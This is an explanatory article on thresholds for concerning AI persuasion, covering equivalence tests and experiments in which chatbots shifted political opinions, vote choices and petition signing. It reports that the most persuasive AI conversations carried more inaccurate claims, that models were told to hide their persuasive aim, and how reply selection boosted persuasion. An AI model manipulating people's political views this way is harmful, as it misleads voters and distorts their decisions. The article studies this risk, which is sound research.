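# The smallest persuasion effect that should cause concern when AI talks with millions of people

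## What is a smallest effect size of concern?

The smallest effect size of concern is the smallest persuasion effect that would justify treating an AI model as a risk. Smaller effects may be real, but whoever sets the threshold has decided to accept them. The idea comes from statistics, where a "smallest effect size of interest" separates effects that matter in practice from effects too small to care about. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI as the "smallest effect size of safety concern". The paper covers how much a model helps people do harmful things, but the same reasoning applies to persuasion.

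The smallest effect size of concern is hard to set for persuasion. Suppose that a woman rates a tax proposal at 50 out of 100, discusses it with a chatbot and then rates it at 52. Hardly anyone would find that alarming, but one model can hold millions of such conversations, and if it argues for the same side in all of them, the small shifts go in the same direction. Election researchers face the same problem with advertising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political adverts at less than one percentage point of vote choice, and notes that shifts of this size can matter a great deal in close races. Researchers disagree about how far reaching millions of people makes a small effect important, and they can argue about it usefully only once it is clear what the 2 points measure.

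### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers measure persuasion with randomised experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant received a random political issue and rated it on a three-item scale from 0 to 100. The treatment group then talked with a language model instructed to argue for a fixed position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the issue again on the same scale. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, which was 9.4 points in the average condition.

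Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. People who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two would mix those differences with the effect of the conversation. The control group also accounts for other things that change answers, such as the day's news or answering the same question twice. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for the ratings people gave before the conversation, because this makes the estimate more precise.

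Some studies don't centre on a comparison with a neutral group. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, randomly assigning each participant to an AI that advocated one of the top two candidates. Nature Asia (2025) noted in its summary that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

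A survey experiment also leaves out reach and persistence, which are both needed to estimate the effect on a whole population. Reach is the share of the population that has the persuasive conversation. Experimenters can't measure it this way because they pay people to take part. Persistence is the fraction of the immediate effect that remains when people make the decision in question, for instance on polling day. Experimenters can measure it only if they contact the same people again later.

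### The units of a persuasion effect

Attitude points are units on a 0–100 scale of agreement or support. Many papers, including the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, label them "percentage points", but a shift of 3 attitude points does not mean that 3% of people changed their vote. Suppose each of 100 people moves from 30 to 32. The average rises by 2 points, and nobody crosses the middle of the scale. If instead four people move from 25 to 75 and the other 96 stay where they are, the average also rises by 2 points, but four people have changed sides.

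The vote-switch effect is the net share of the people reached who change sides, in percentage points. If five people in a hundred switch towards a candidate and three switch away, the effect is 2 percentage points. In the example above, the effect is zero in one case and 4 percentage points in the other, assuming that people vote in line with their ratings.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 2 points equals 0.08 standard deviations. On an issue where people already agree and the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same shift equals 0.2 standard deviations. The converted figure therefore depends on the audience as well as the persuader.

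Some studies report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes, such as voting or signing a petition. The odds are the number of people who say yes for each one who says no, and the odds ratio is the odds with the conversation divided by the odds without it. A rise from 50% to 52% gives an odds ratio of about 1.08, and a rise from 5% to 7% gives about 1.43. Both rises add two people in every hundred, so an odds ratio is hard to interpret without the starting percentage.

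### Figures that get mistaken for a threshold

Setting a smallest effect size of concern means judging how much influence is tolerable. Reusing a number already in the study is tempting because it avoids that judgement.

Statistical significance is the standard most often borrowed to decide whether an effect is large enough to matter. A result is significant when the data would be surprising if the true effect were zero. This depends on the number of observations as much as on the size of the effect, so a large enough experiment can make almost any difference significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, has more than eleven thousand paired trials and acknowledges that, with this many, an effect far too small to matter would still be distinguishable from chance. Studies of AI persuasion now have tens of thousands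 of participants, so they have the same problem.

Another candidate is the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect, usually defined as the effect it would have an 80% chance of finding. A study with only 300 participants will probably miss a shift of 2 points, but that doesn't make the shift less harmful. The figure is still worth reporting because it limits what can be concluded from a null result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sensibly treats a non-significant finding as a "bounded absence" only above the minimum detectable effect of its design. That minimum also depends on what counts as a separate observation. One of the paper's conclusions rests on 195 test items from only 75 distinct prompts, and counting by prompt would make the minimum detectable effect materially larger.

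The psychologist Jacob Cohen called an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that convention, the 2 points in the tax example fall well short of "small". Cohen himself warned that the words were relative to the field and the method, and recommended them only where no better basis was available. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018), in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, consider such benchmarks the weakest possible justification for a threshold. They prefer figures linked to consequences. In their example from medicine, researchers asked 1,039 patients when they felt that their depression had improved, and calculated the corresponding change on a standard questionnaire. Cohen's labels leave out what matters most for persuasion at scale, which is how many people have the conversation and what they do afterwards.

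### Why "no significant effect" does not mean "harmless"

If a developer tests a model on a few hundred people and finds no significant effect on their opinions, that does not show that the model is not persuasive. This mistake has a long history in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

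Such errors made doctors slow to appreciate streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials of this kind of treatment reached statistical significance, so most looked like failures, but all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

Researchers still treat non-significant results as evidence of no meaningful effect, despite three decades of warnings. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, and the University of Oxford, in its announcement of their paper, says it occurs in about half of research papers and conference presentations. A non-significant p-value alone cannot show whether there is no meaningful effect or whether there is one and the study was too small or too noisy to find it.

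An equivalence test checks whether an effect is smaller than the smallest effect size of concern, which is used as the equivalence bound. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least as large as this bound. If the data make an effect of that size implausible, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the true effect is smaller.

The table shows four invented studies, with a bound of 3 attitude points and a standard deviation of 25. The last column uses the 90% interval, which is the convention for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

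| Study | People per group | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Evidence that the effect is below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | −4.9 to 8.9 | No | No |
| B | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2,000 | 5.0 | 3.5 to 6.5 | Yes | No |
| D | 2,000 | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 | No | Yes |

Studies A and D would both appear in a summary as "no significant effect", but A is compatible with an effect almost three times the bound. Study B's result is good news for the developer even though the effect it found is significant.

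Changing the null hypothesis also shifts the burden of proof. Under an ordinary test, the model is presumed harmless until somebody shows an effect, so a developer who wants to find no effect has a reason to run a small study. Under an equivalence test, a small study will usually be inconclusive, and the developer has to run a better one. Vaccaro and colleagues think this suits safety work, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They ask for studies with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and for equivalence tests in place of statements that there was "no significant difference". Altman and Bland had similarly doubted that absence of evidence could justify inaction in public health. They thought the need for further studies depends on how serious the suspected harm is and how widespread the exposure is, and exposure to a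 chatbot that talks to millions of people is very widespread.

### From drug trials to psychology and AI

Equivalence tests come from drug regulation. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active substance into the blood as the original does, and failing to find a difference is poor evidence of that. By the 1980s, the statisticians Hauck and Anderson had explained why "no difference" was the wrong null hypothesis for this purpose, and Westlake had recommended using confidence intervals. Many applicants still kept testing for a difference, and added an estimate of how likely their study was to detect one.

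In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, of the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that the old method could pass an imprecise study and fail a more precise one. In one of his examples, two products count as equivalent if they differ by no more than 20 units. A study that observes a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 passes. A study that observes the same difference with a standard error of 2 fails, because its greater precision makes the difference statistically distinguishable from zero. His alternative runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and declares equivalence only if both show that the difference is within the limits. Drugs need two limits because too much of a substance can be as bad as too little. For a model that argues one side of an issue, the upper limit is normally the one that matters.

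Schuirmann also had a view on who should choose the limits: experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!"

Psychologists took up the method much later. Lakens, Scheel and Isager presented it as a way to show that a meaningful effect is absent, which the ordinary test cannot do. Much of their tutorial explains how to justify the threshold. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, holds that researchers should choose and justify the threshold before they see the data. This rule matters in safety testing because a company that picks its threshold afterwards can always pick one that its model passes.

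Several recent AI papers have instead calculated the tightest bound that their data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, meaning that they rule out effects above a certain size but don't imply that smaller effects are negligible. Koobs and Koning (2026), at Erasmus University Rotterdam, go further and question whether researchers should reduce the problem to a single margin at all. That seems reasonable for scientific reporting, but someone who must decide whether to release a model still has to choose a threshold. An exclusion bound of, say, 4 points helps only if that person already has a view on whether a 4-point effect would be concerning.

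### What a threshold needs

A threshold has to refer to an outcome that matters, and a change in attitude may be a poor measure of one. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and behaviour after conversations with AI. In their second experiment, the conversations raised support for a petition by 0.15 standard deviations, less than a small effect by Cohen's standard, but raised the share of people who signed it by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that the conditions that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. The caution set out above applies to this null result, because a comparison across 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other could easily miss a moderate correlation. But the prompt that told the model to focus on information was among the best at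 changing opinions and the worst of eight at producing signatures, so a test of opinions alone could well rank models or prompts in the wrong order.

A smallest effect size of concern also needs an explanation of how one conversation could lead to that outcome. The effect on an election depends on how many people the AI reaches, how long their changes in opinion last, and whether those changes affect their votes. Each of these factors can shrink the effect considerably. Without such an explanation, a bound in attitude points has no known consequence.

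Finally, someone has to choose a baseline to compare the AI with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measures the AI's effects relative to a chat about a non-political topic and compares them with the effects of human persuaders. Vaccaro and colleagues would compare a person who has the model with a person who has only conventional tools, such as a search engine. The choice of baseline can determine whether an effect is large enough to cause concern. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model, an advantage of 41%. That implies an effect of roughly 10 points compared with no persuasion. If the smallest effect of concern were 5 points, GPT-4o would exceed it when compared with no persuasion but not when compared with the written message.

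## How far do conversations with AI move people?

A single conversation with a strong model instructed to persuade moves people's political opinions by roughly 9 to 12 attitude points, compared with no such conversation. The shift is smaller in a contest between two famous candidates. In the two projects that contacted people again after a month, between a quarter and two fifths of the original shift remained. In two experiments, AI conversations also raised the share of people who signed a petition by 13 and 20 percentage points, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

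Three research projects supply these figures. They used different comparison groups, so nobody can simply line up their headline results and rank them.

### Policy issues in Britain

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. All were adults in the United Kingdom who answer paid surveys on Prolific. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in all. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

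The average effect of 9.4 points covers models of very different strength. The table compares some of them, without extra training in persuasion, with the control group. The estimates come from separate experiments in the series, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Effect in attitude points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.7 | 0.5 to 2.8 |
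| Llama3.1-8B | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.5 | 7.2 to 9.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 8.6 | 7.8 to 9.4 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 7.9 to 10.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 to 11.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 11.8 | 11.0 to 12.6 |

Qwen and Llama model names end with the model's size in billions of parameters. If the smallest effect size of concern were 3 points, only the two smallest models would pass an equivalence test, because only their intervals end below 3. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years before GPT-4.5, would fail by a wide margin, so a bound that low would not separate new models from ones that had been in public use for years.

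Larger models were generally more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). On that basis, Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the best ones they tested would gain about 3.2 points. The prediction is uncertain for commercial models. Among models that companies had trained further by their own undisclosed methods, the gain for a tenfold increase was only 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). The two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably about the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so what a developer does to a model after its initial training can evidently matter more than its size.

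The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, which started at 7.3, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial models. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the method raised the small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with GPT-4o. Further training on 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no significant difference.

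The model's instructions mattered about as much. Prompting it to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for prompting it only to be as persuasive as it could, an estimated difference of 2.3 points (1.8 to 2.8). Giving the model information about the person it was talking to, which many people regard as the main danger, added only 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6).

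A model's persuasion effect therefore depends on how it is used. The same model can test above or below a limit of, say, 9 points, depending on whether the tester asks it for facts. A developer who measures a 6-point effect in a small open-source model also can't promise that the effect will stay near 6 when others use it, since anyone with a modest budget can add the reply-picking step.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, prompt, training and personal information would persuade best. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed with the AI's position. This is the largest average effect in the project, although it comes from only 500 conversations and not from a new test of the winning combination. The average conversation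 also had a larger effect on initial opponents (15.2 points), who have more room to move. The AI was less accurate in the top 500 conversations, where it made an average of 22.5 checkable claims and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

A written message can produce much of the effect of a conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points (5.0 to 7.2), and a conversation with the same model moved people by 8.8 points (8.0 to 9.6). The difference, estimated directly, is 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.4). With GPT-4.5, a message moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6 points to that.

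### Candidates in three elections

People's views of candidates they have known for years are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues analysed data from 2,306 people in the United States during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,530 in Canada before the federal election and 2,118 in Poland before the presidential election. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (firmly for one leading candidate) to 100 (firmly for the other).

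None of the three election experiments had a neutral control group, so Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked with an AI promoting one candidate with people who had talked with an AI promoting the rival. Both groups included supporters and opponents. The groups ended 2.9 points apart in the United States (2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 points apart in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 points apart in Poland (6.7 to 13.2).

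The gap between two opposing persuaders is larger than the effect of either one, provided that each moves people toward its own side. If the pro-Harris and pro-Trump models were equally persuasive, each moved people about 1.4 points from where they would otherwise have been. On the same assumption, the models in Canada and Poland each moved people about 5 points. The design cannot show whether the opposing models were equally persuasive. The British average of 9.4 points compares people who talked with a persuasive AI with people who did not, so it measures a different effect from the Canadian result of 10 points, which compares people who talked with AIs on opposing sides.

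The reported changes in vote choice have the same limitation, and they are not measured against a control group. In the American experiment, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking with the pro-Harris AI than after talking with the pro-Trump AI (1.7 to 4.4). The share for Trump was 2.2 points higher with the pro-Trump AI (1.0 to 3.4). The corresponding gaps in Canada were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and those in the first round of the Polish election were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

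Lin and colleagues also compared people's answers before and after the conversation. The share of participants choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. These figures come closer to the effect of a single persuader, but without a control group they also include anything else that makes people answer differently the second time. For example, among Canadians who supported Carney and had put their likelihood of voting at 100, the average fell by 1.2 points after a conversation with the pro-Carney AI. The AI probably didn't put them off voting, because people at the top of a scale can only move down, so any random change in their answers looks like a decline.

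A candidate's share can rise without anyone switching from the other candidate. About a tenth of the American participants named neither Harris nor Trump, and any who then chose one of them would have raised that candidate's share. The more this happened, the further the vote-switch effect would fall below the rise in share.

*Nature*'s referees raised the same concern about an earlier version of the paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In the peer review file, one pointed out that a participant who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed 50. Another doubted that 2 or 3 points would have a meaningful effect in a national election where voters hear many competing messages. The vote-choice figures partly address this criticism, because some people did change the candidate they named. But Lin and colleagues label the US figures exploratory,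 meaning they had not committed to this analysis before seeing the data.

Lin and colleagues did use a control group in another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic substances. Strong opponents who talked with the AI ended 14.8 points more favourable than those in the control group (6.0 to 23.7), and strong supporters ended 5.6 points less favourable (2.3 to 8.9). These groups had only 99 and 209 people, so the intervals are wide. Among 193 people without extreme views, those whose AI argued for "yes" and those whose AI argued for "no" ended 22.7 points apart, almost eight times the gap in the presidential experiment.

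Familiarity is the most likely explanation. Most Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for a decade but had probably given little thought to psychedelics. A developer who tested a model only on presidential candidates could report a reassuringly small effect even if the model greatly shifts people's views on local ballot questions, where a few thousand votes may decide the result.

Facts mattered here as they did in Britain. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland.

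### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month later and repeated the comparison between people who had talked with GPT-4o and the control group. The effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2), or 36% of its initial size. In a separate set of conversations on a wider range of issues, it fell from 9.0 points to 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6), or 42% of its initial size.

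The written message's effect faded less, falling by about half, from 6.1 points to 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5). After a month, the 200-word message and the conversation therefore had almost the same effect relative to the control group, 3.0 and 3.2 points. The data are too imprecise to rule out a remaining advantage of a point or so for the conversation. But if a threshold concerns decisions that people make weeks later, and the baseline is a static text, most of the extra risk from conversation may have gone by the time they decide.

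In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. In their main analysis, for every point someone had moved during the conversation, 0.34 points remained (0.23 to 0.44). If everyone who didn't respond had returned completely to their old view, the figure would be 0.25.

This is weaker evidence than the British comparison, because people were randomly assigned which AI they talked with, but not how far they moved. Someone already drifting towards Harris might have shifted between the "before" and "after" ratings, and still been there a month later, even without the AI. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because only about eight minutes separated the two ratings.

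They also compared the two randomised groups directly at the follow-up. The remaining effect was roughly 0.75 points, or 26% of the original, which was not significantly different from zero. The effect may well have lasted, because in simulations by Lin and colleagues this comparison detected a real lasting effect only 41% of the time. The vote-choice results show how noisy the comparison is. At the follow-up, the gap in support for Harris was 3.0 percentage points (0.4 to 5.5), almost exactly what it had been at the start, while the gap in support for Trump was 0.04 (−2.6 to 2.6). Chance is a more plausible explanation for this difference than one AI's influence lasting in full while the other's disappeared.

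For Britain, a reasonable working assumption is that about 40% of the effect remains after a month. For the American election, the share could be a third or a quarter, and the direct evidence is compatible with none of the effect remaining. Both projects had only one follow-up, so they provide little evidence of how much remains after three days or a week, the period that matters for a conversation late in a campaign.

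### Opinions and actions

Signing a petition or giving money is a bigger commitment than moving a slider. In the 2026 petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the United Kingdom in two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. An AI tried to persuade each participant in the treatment group to sign a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform, child poverty or facial recognition. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

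To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who finished. They also told the models not to reveal their aim of persuading participants, whereas Nature Asia noted that participants in the election experiments knew the models were trying to persuade them.

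The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in September and 19.7 in March. The effects on donations were smaller. In September, participants gave the organisation £0.08 more of their bonus on average, and they were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could redirect the money to another charity. In March, they were 6.1 points more likely to allot it a small sum. The researchers also let people raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 times more, but this result was no longer significant without the child poverty petition.

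The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in September and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in March. With so few data points, a standard approximation gives wide ranges for both correlations, from about −0.5 to 0.55 in September and about −0.6 to 0.8 in March. The data rule out little beyond a near-perfect correlation in September.

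The individual results are more informative than the correlations. In March, the strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not significantly different from zero, but all eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.02 would be half a point. Given enough participants to measure it precisely, that effect would fall below an attitude threshold of 3 points, but the strategy would still get about one person in six to sign a petition they would not otherwise have signed.

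Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by noting that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among people who did. Political scientists call getting sympathisers to act "mobilisation". Lin and colleagues saw signs of it in the American election. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump AI than after talking with the pro-Harris AI, and Harris supporters showed a similar gap in the other direction.

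A threshold based on attitudes can miss mobilisation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 people already support a petition, but only 120 would sign it unprompted. An AI talks with all 1,000 and changes nobody's opinion, but it persuades another 100 supporters to sign. The average attitude stays the same, while the share of people who sign rises by 10 percentage points, from 12% to 22%. An equivalence test on attitudes would correctly conclude that the effect on attitudes is below the bound, even though the number of signatures nearly doubled.

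What persuades people also seems to differ from what makes them act. Across the conditions, the more people said they had learned, the more their opinions had changed (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments). Signing showed no such link, with correlations close to −0.15. The effects on signing ranged from 16.2 percentage points for the prompt that focused on facts to 23.7 for one that described all the strategies and let the model choose.

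How far this extends to voting is unclear. In the election experiments, candidate preference and stated vote choice moved by broadly similar amounts, which suggests that an attitude test would be a reasonable guide there. But both measures are survey answers about the same two candidates, given minutes apart. Signing a petition also takes far less effort than going to a polling station, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their results may not carry over to more demanding behaviour. Until someone measures both attitudes and behaviour in the same election, a developer worried about turnout or donations needs a separate bound for each and can't rely on one for attitudes.

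### What paid, attentive volunteers can show

The table shows the three kinds of outcome separately. Figures in brackets are 95% intervals, and a dash means there is no result in that unit.

| Experiment and comparison | Attitude points | Vote choice (percentage points) | Action (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK policy issues: average AI conversation against no persuasion | 9.4 | – | – |
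| UK policy issues: GPT-4o conversation against no persuasion | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | – | – |
| The same, one month later | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | – | – |
| US presidency: AI for one candidate against AI for the other | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4); Trump 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | – |
| Canada: AI for one candidate against AI for the other | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8); Poilievre 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | – |
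| Poland, first round: AI for one candidate against AI for the other | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4); Nawrocki 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) | – |
| Massachusetts ballot question: strong opponents, AI against control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) | – | – |
| UK petitions, September 2025: persuasive against neutral AI conversation | – | – | Signing 12.8 |
| UK petitions, March 2026: persuasive against neutral AI conversation | – (0.15 standard deviations) | – | Signing 19.7 |

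Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. That doesn't undermine the basic finding, because the researchers assigned the conversations at random and very few people dropped out (between 2% and 4% in the British experiments). The petition study found an effect on behaviour that involved some sacrifice, so it is hard to argue that participants were merely giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The British opinion shifts that persisted after a month are also evidence against that explanation.

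Differences between models or prompts probably carry over to people outside a study better than the size of any one effect does. If one model is 3 points more persuasive than another among Prolific users, it is likely to be more persuasive among the general public too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which effects among online survey workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. They also reweighted their own data to match the British census on age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed.

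The effects measured in these experiments are probably larger than those of an ordinary encounter with a persuasive AI, partly because participants were paid. Someone who sits through seven turns about planning law for a fee might close the window after one at home, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as a critical bottleneck for AI persuasion in the real world. One of the *Nature* referees added that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than people who don't. Participants also got no opposing arguments from a friend, a newspaper or a rival chatbot during the conversation.

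These estimates could be too small because the experiments measured how a single conversation changes a person's view of a single issue. Many people talk with the same AI system every day. If it leaned in one direction each time, the shifts might add up, or people might notice and stop listening. The experiments don't show which would happen, but they do provide an estimate of the effect of one completed conversation on a person who was willing to have it, which is the quantity a developer can test against a bound.

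## How does an effect per conversation become an effect on a population?

A conversation that moves 2 in every 100 people to a candidate will usually move an electorate by much less than 2 points, because most voters never have the conversation and part of the effect fades before polling day. If a tenth of voters talk with the AI and a third of the effect lasts, the electorate moves by less than a tenth of a point. Two especially uncertain inputs are how many people the AI reaches and whether it pushes them all the same way.

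### The formula

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

*shift in a side's support = reach × vote-switch effect × persistence × net direction*

Net direction is the share of the persuasion that favours one side minus the share that favours the other. It is 1 if all the persuasion favours one side, 0 if the effects on the two sides cancel out, and 0.2 if the split is 60–40.

Here is a worked example with invented inputs. An election has 10 million voters, and an AI argues for candidate A.

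- Reach is 10%, so 1 million voters talk with the AI.
- The vote-switch effect is 2 percentage points, so A gains a net 20,000 supporters at first.
- Persistence is one third, so about 6,700 of them still support A on polling day.
- Net direction is 1, because the AI never argues for B.

A's support therefore rises by about 6,700 votes in 10 million, or 0.067 percentage points. The margin between the candidates changes by twice as much, because each switch gives A a vote and takes one from B. If the two had been tied, A would now win by about 13,300 votes, or 0.13 points.

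The doubling applies only to people who switch candidates. Someone who would have stayed at home but votes for A instead moves the margin by one vote. The formula leaves these people out, so it understates the effect of an AI that is better at mobilising supporters than at converting opponents, as the petition experiments suggest some are. A fuller calculation would estimate the turnout effect separately and add it.

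Conversations can change people's votes even when the net direction is zero, but the formula measures only the effect on the outcome. If half of the conversations in the example had favoured B, about 3,300 people would have moved each way and the result would have stayed the same. Someone who objects to AI systems changing votes at all would still count those 6,700 people.

The 2 points in the example are close to Harris's gain in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues. News reports often give larger numbers. In AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior researcher on that project, says that about one in 25 American participants switched, and roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland. These figures probably describe the gap between people who talked with opposing AIs. If so, using them in the formula would roughly double the estimated effect of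 a single persuader.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose the vote-switch effect is 4 points for half of the electorate, and nothing moves the other half. The average effect is 2 points, but an AI that talks only with the immovable half changes no votes. The vote-switch effect has to describe the people the AI reaches, who may differ from the people in the experiment.

### What it costs to start a conversation

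Political scientists distinguish two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They point out that almost all earlier research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance, among people whom the researchers had already recruited.

To measure acceptance, the researchers ran two survey experiments. The abstract gives a total of 10,417 participants, but the two experiments' sizes add up to 10,465. In the first, some people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants'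 access to benefits, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no detectable difference.

The experiment was large enough that the lack of a significant difference is informative. A rough calculation from the reported p-value gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.07 points for the chatbot's immediate advantage over the video, so any advantage was probably less than a fifth of the total effect.

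In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were immigration, transgender people's access to toilets and the minimum wage. On the minimum wage, both the chatbot and the advert argued the conservative side. Across the three topics, the adverts did better by 0.06 points on the five-point scale, and the two methods were level on the share of people who ended up supporting the position.

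Next, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of a vote by each method. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video had raised support for the college policy by about 13 percentage points initially and 5 at the follow-up. They treated those 5 points as five votes for every hundred people who used the chatbot or watched the video. That figure already accounts for how much the effect had faded by the follow-up, but it assumes that agreeing with a policy translates into voting for a candidate. Many people could come to favour cheaper college fees for immigrants and still vote as they always have.

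Chen and colleagues used unskippable YouTube adverts as their example of ordinary campaigning. Viewers waiting for another video pay less attention than survey participants told to watch carefully, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues chose 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05. Practitioners reported paying $50 for a thousand views during the 2024 campaign, and at that effect size a thousand views would produce half a vote.

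The researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk with the chatbot: ads on Meta's platforms, Meta ads offering a $1 payment, and hiring participants on Prolific. At five votes per hundred conversations, each vote takes 20 conversations.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
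| Chatbot, participants hired on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 |

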